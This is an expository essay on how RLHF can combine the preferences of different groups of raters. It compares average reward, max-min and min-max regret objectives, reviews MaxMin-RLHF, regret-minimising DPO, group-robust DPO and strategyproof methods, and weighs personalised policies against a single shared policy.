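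Supporters of the average count everyone's gains and losses equally. Choosing A over C gives one extra unit to each of 80 people in every 100 and takes three units from each of the other 20, so the total gain is 80 units and the total loss is 60. Aouad and colleagues defend this objective with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to their own rewards, which describe outcomes that are certain, not gambles.

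Supporters of max-min object that a sum ignores how rewards are distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a world where half the people have welfare 1 and the rest have 0, which has the same total welfare as a world where everyone has 0.5. Max-min follows the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to whoever is worst off. But this can mean large losses for everyone else. Choosing response B over C takes three units of reward from each member of the majority to give each member of the minority two.

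Min-max regret compares what each type gets with what that type could have had. Response C leaves the majority one unit short of its favourite and the minority two units short. (A policy that gives C 80% of the time and B 20% of the time does slightly better, with a largest expected regret of 1.6.)

We can also express these choices as weights on the two groups. In a weighted sum, A ranks first if the second group's weight is below 25%, C if it is between 25% and 60%, and B if it is above 60%. Max-min chooses B, so it in effect gives the second group at least 60% of the weight, although that group is only a fifth of the population. *MPO* (2025) also derives max-min from a weighted sum, using whichever weights make the total lowest.

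### Comparing rewards between people

Adding 6 to all of the second group's rewards makes A, B and C worth 6, 11 and 9 to it. This would not affect any comparison, since choices depend only on reward differences. The options' lowest rewards across groups become 6, 6 and 9, so max-min now selects C instead of B. The averages all rise by 1.2, which leaves A first, and the regrets don't change.

Scaling up a group's rewards can affect all three objectives. If we triple the second group's original rewards to 0, 15 and 9, the average and max-min both favour C, and min-max regret favours B. This matters in practice because careful raters can look like raters with strong preferences under the Bradley–Terry model.

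Another weakness of min-max regret is that adding a response the rule doesn't select can change its choice. Suppose a fourth response is worth 0 to the first group and 9 to the second. This raises the second group's regret for each of the other three by 4, so B now has the smallest maximum regret and the rule selects it instead of C.

| Objective | Add a constant to one type's rewards | Stretch one type's rewards | Add a response that the objective doesn't select |
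|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Max-min | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Min-max regret | No effect | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Separate policies | No effect | No effect | No effect |

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises decades of work on this problem by welfare economists. Kenneth Arrow proved that, if we know only how each person ranks the options, no rule for combining the rankings can meet a few modest requirements without making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that allowing some comparison of welfare between people changes this conclusion. Later work established which rules each degree of comparability permits.

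*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* bases its case for the average reward on a result of this kind. Let $f$ combine the types' rewards for a response, $\mathbf r(y)$, into a single score. The data fit $\mathbf r(y)+\mathbf c$ as well as $\mathbf r(y)$, whatever constants $\mathbf c$ contains, so $f$ should rank responses the same way for every $\mathbf c$. The proof takes this to mean that the gap between two responses' scores can depend only on the gaps between their rewards. If $\mathbf d$ lists how much more each type values one response than another, the first must score $\psi(\mathbf d)$ more, for some function $\psi$, whatever the rewards themselves are. Raising the rewards by $\mathbf d$ and then by $\mathbf e$ must therefore add as much to the score as raising them by both at once:

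$$\psi(\mathbf d+\mathbf e)=\psi(\mathbf d)+\psi(\mathbf e)$$

If $f$ is continuous or monotone, $\psi$ must be linear, which makes $f$ affine, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant. (The exponential of a weighted sum would also pass the test, but it ranks responses in the same order as the weighted sum.) The paper therefore accepts only affine aggregation and favours equal weights, because unequal ones need a strong justification.

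This is a good argument against applying max-min to rewards learned only from comparisons. As an argument for the average, it depends on three assumptions.

The theorem assumes that a response's score depends only on that response's rewards. Regret also depends on the reward of each type's favourite response, so the theorem doesn't cover min-max regret, even though the unknown constants in the rewards don't affect it. The paper makes the same point about the Borda count.

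The theorem also assumes that every type has the same choice model and noise level, which fixes the scale of their rewards. If some types choose more carefully than others by an unknown amount, each type's rewards can be rescaled without changing the fit to the data. The average then fails the test too, and the only weighted sums that pass give all the weight to one type. A developer who rejects max-min because it depends on an arbitrary zero therefore has a similar reason to doubt the average, which depends on an arbitrary scale.

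Finally, the developer must have no information besides the comparisons. A common way to add information is to assume that everyone's rewards run between 0 and 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to measure lost welfare. If we rescale each group's rewards so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1, the three responses are worth 1, 0 and 0.75 to the first group and 0, 1 and 0.6 to the second. The average still favours A, while max-min and min-max regret both favour C. These two rules always agree on this scale because regret is one minus reward. But rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, including people who hardly care.

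Giving raters the same scale doesn't solve the problem either. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that, on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give scores from 0 to 10 and another from 90 to 100. It suggests that fixed reference points might help in tasks like machine translation, where the developer can show everyone a correct and an incorrect translation. For a chatbot, a refusal to answer might serve as a common zero, although people may not find refusals equally bad.

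### MaxMin-RLHF

In 2024, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training a chatbot for its worst-off type. Their method first learns $K$ reward models by EM with hard assignment, so each rater's data go entirely to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then looks for the policy

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\;\min_k\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_k(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

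where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. In each round, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and takes a reinforcement learning step towards that type's reward.

They motivate the method with an impossibility result for a single reward function. A pooled fit matches the population's average choice probabilities. With two types, these probabilities lie a fraction $1-\alpha_k$ of the way from type $k$ to the other type, where $\alpha_k$ is type $k$'s share. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the distance between the pooled weights $\hat\theta$ and the type's own weights $\theta_k$ is at least

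$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_k\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\alpha_k)}{4D}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the type's preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features. The theorem converts this into a minimum loss for type $k$, relative to that type's best policy. The minimum is largest for small, distinctive types, and it grows as the penalty weakens.

The theorem is less specific to pooling than its name suggests. If two types have different best policies, any single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, will be suboptimal for at least one of them. The result therefore supports using several policies at least as much as it supports learning several reward functions.

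Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which wrote film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This is an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

The larger experiments used the open model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The training data came from 60 simulated users, half from each of two groups with different preferences. EM assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. A single reward model became much less accurate for the minority as the group sizes became less equal. Its accuracy was 67% and 70% for two equal groups, but 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority when the majority was ten times larger.

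They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy's answers to those of the original model, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the win rates for both groups, in per cent, with the majority first where the groups are unequal:

| Preference dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ratio 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
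| P2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The minority's win rate is about 10 to 15 points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward trained on the 10:1 data. But the description of the experiment suggests that MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equal groups. If so, the middle column is the fairer comparison, and the gains there range from 1 to 8 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show that the method can find and protect a minority that supplies only a tenth of the data.

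The unknown constants also affect the algorithm directly. It trains each reward model only on comparisons, so each model's zero point is arbitrary, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this. If one model's scores happen to be lower throughout, the algorithm will keep treating that model's type as the worst off, however well the policy serves it.

Max-min also needs more informative data than the average does. Halpern and colleagues point out that one pairwise comparison per rater isn't enough for an egalitarian objective, because opposite tastes cancel out.

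### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret instead, which avoids the problem of unknown constants. They start from the $K$ policies that EM-DPO trains for the inferred types. The regret of type $k$ under a shared policy $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}[r_k(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_k(x,y)]$$

where $\pi_k$ is the type's own policy. As in DPO, they calculate reward differences from the policies' log ratios, so they don't need a reward model.

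Their algorithm gives each type a weight, equal at first. In each round, it runs DPO on a few batches, giving more influence to raters who probably belong to heavily weighted types. It then calculates each type's regret and multiplies that type's weight by an exponential of the regret, so the types that the policy serves worst count for more in the next round. This approximates the full problem, which would require generating new responses and scoring them with all $K$ policies at every step. Another version only looks for the best mixture of the $K$ existing policies, which needs no further training.

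The table gives the largest regret of any inferred type:

| Method | GlobalOpinionQA | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Single DPO policy | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the $K$ policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The method cut the largest regret among types by 46% on the national polls and by 17% on the personality data, compared with a single DPO policy. On the personality data, another type's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74, a trade-off the objective allows.

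These figures are hard to interpret because they measure regret for the types EM-DPO inferred, using the policies it trained for those types. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that EM-DPO identified the types correctly, which is doubtful for the personality data, where it fitted four types to three true personalities. The results show that the algorithm works as intended on the types it is given, but measuring regret against the simulated raters' true rewards would show whether real groups benefit.

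### Protecting groups with known labels

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. They minimise the highest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g)$$

where $\mathcal D_g$ is group $g$'s data. During training, groups with high accumulated losses get more weight. They also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. The method is therefore closer to personalising one model than to finding a compromise.

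Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of their method with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using poll answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and made losses more equal across countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that had started with lower accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues note that the method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can reduce average performance. They suggest a parameter for trading average performance against worst-case performance but leave open how to set it.

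A group's loss doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero of its rewards, which is an advantage over max-min. But loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, not how well the system serves that group. If one group picks its favourite 60% of the time and another 95% of the time, even a model that predicts these rates exactly has losses of 0.67 and 0.20. The algorithm would keep giving weight to the less consistent group when there was nothing left to learn about it.

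### Raters who misreport their preferences

The objectives so far assume that raters answer honestly, but all three rules for a shared policy can reward dishonesty. In the opening example, the second group gets nothing under the average. If it pretends that C is worth 5 to it instead of 3, C overtakes A and the group gets 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the group only has to choose C over A 99% of the time instead of 95%. Under max-min, the majority can change the chosen option from B to C by claiming that B is worth only 2 to it. Under min-max regret, the minority can change it from C to B by claiming that B is worth 8 to it.

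*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that raters can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and an earlier method for maximising average reward by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can remove nearly all of the achievable average reward by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, to steer the policy towards responses that the rater likes for other reasons.

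They also show that a complete solution would greatly reduce the average reward that can be guaranteed. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. The proof uses a voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

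One compromise is to estimate each rater's reward weights separately, take the median of each weight across raters, and choose a policy cautiously given the uncertainty in the estimates. One exaggerated weight hardly moves a median, which limits how much a rater can gain by lying, and this limit shrinks as each rater supplies more labels. This guarantee against lying requires that policies can vary each feature independently of the others. The average reward also provably approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and labels grow, but the proof relies on the median being close to the mean. If 80% of raters share one set of weights and 20% share another, the median is the majority's weight, so the minority has no influence, however strong its preferences.

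The paper doesn't measure how often raters lie. Hired raters who never use the product have little reason to lie, but users have much more reason if they expect their feedback to change a chatbot's political answers.

### Errors in the estimated types

Mistakes about the types affect the objectives differently. The average depends on the types' shares. In the example, estimating the second group's share at 26% when it is 20% is enough to make C come first. Choosing C instead of A lowers the true average by only 0.2.

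Max-min and min-max regret ignore each type's share of the raters, so types that don't exist can distort them more. Suppose EM creates a third type from 1% of the raters, and this type values B at 0 and C at 1. Max-min then favours C instead of B, whatever the other 99% want. Similarly, *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* avoids egalitarian objectives because one person with zero welfare can determine the result for everyone.

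Small types also have the least data, so their reward estimates are the noisiest. A rule based on the lowest reward or the largest regret will tend to select types whose reward is underestimated or whose regret is overestimated. A developer could limit this by ignoring types below a minimum size, or by giving small types extra weight only if they reappear in a second sample of raters. EM could also make the opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, and merge a badly served minority with a larger type, in which case no choice of objective can protect that minority.

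A developer who has chosen to optimise average welfare can also check the weights on the training data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers how average welfare would change if one source of data counted slightly more. With the best possible weights, each of these effects would be zero, but ordinary RLHF only guarantees that they cancel out across sources.

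### One policy or several

A separate policy for each type gives the best result in every column of the first table and doesn't require comparing rewards between people. It also removes most of the raters' reason to lie, since each type's labels affect only its own policy. If people want different things and their choices affect nobody else, there is little reason to impose a compromise.

However, the system has to recognise which group each user belongs to. Suppose it does so correctly with probability $q$, and gives A to apparent members of the first group and B to apparent members of the second. The average reward is $4.8+4.2q$, which exceeds the 8.0 from giving everyone A only if $q$ is above 76%. The system can do better by taking its uncertainty into account: it should give A to a user whose probability of belonging to the second group is below 25%, C if the probability is between 25%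 and 60%, and B if it is higher. These thresholds are the same as for the weighted sum, and they depend on the scale of each group's rewards. So the system still has to compare rewards across types whenever it is unsure of a user's type.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single policy may also be better when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A user who prefers flattering falsehoods would get them from a policy trained for that user's type. Dangerous instructions often harm people other than the user who asked for them, and the user's reward function does not include those people's rewards.

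These objections are much weaker for length, tone and level of detail, so it would be sensible to personalise those and keep one policy for factual accuracy and safety. Some cases would remain difficult, such as how to present a contested moral question, which some people see as a matter of taste and others as a matter of truth. Letting users choose among a few styles would also avoid inferring their types, although many people never change default settings.

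### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Some disagreements about objectives are about facts that researchers can measure, such as how much max-min lowers average reward, how reliably a system recognises types, and whether raters misreport. If types differ only slightly, all four approaches will choose similar responses and the simplest one will do. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should first ask how far a label reflects a preference at all, since no aggregation rule can recover preferences that people don't have.

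Comparing rewards across raters is partly a factual matter, because response times, payments or agreed reference points can provide evidence about how much people care. But someone must still decide whether a person who feels everything intensely should count for more than a calmer one, or whether to rescale their rewards so that both count equally.

Even if everyone agreed on the rewards in the example, choosing between A and C would still mean deciding whether a gain of one unit for each of 80 people justifies a loss of three units for each of 20. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* accepts that this is a social and policy question and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, even though its theorem favours weighted sums. Developers also have to decide whose rewards to include. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, a reward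 model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't represent society's preferences. Even a representative sample of users would leave out people who never use the system but are affected by it.
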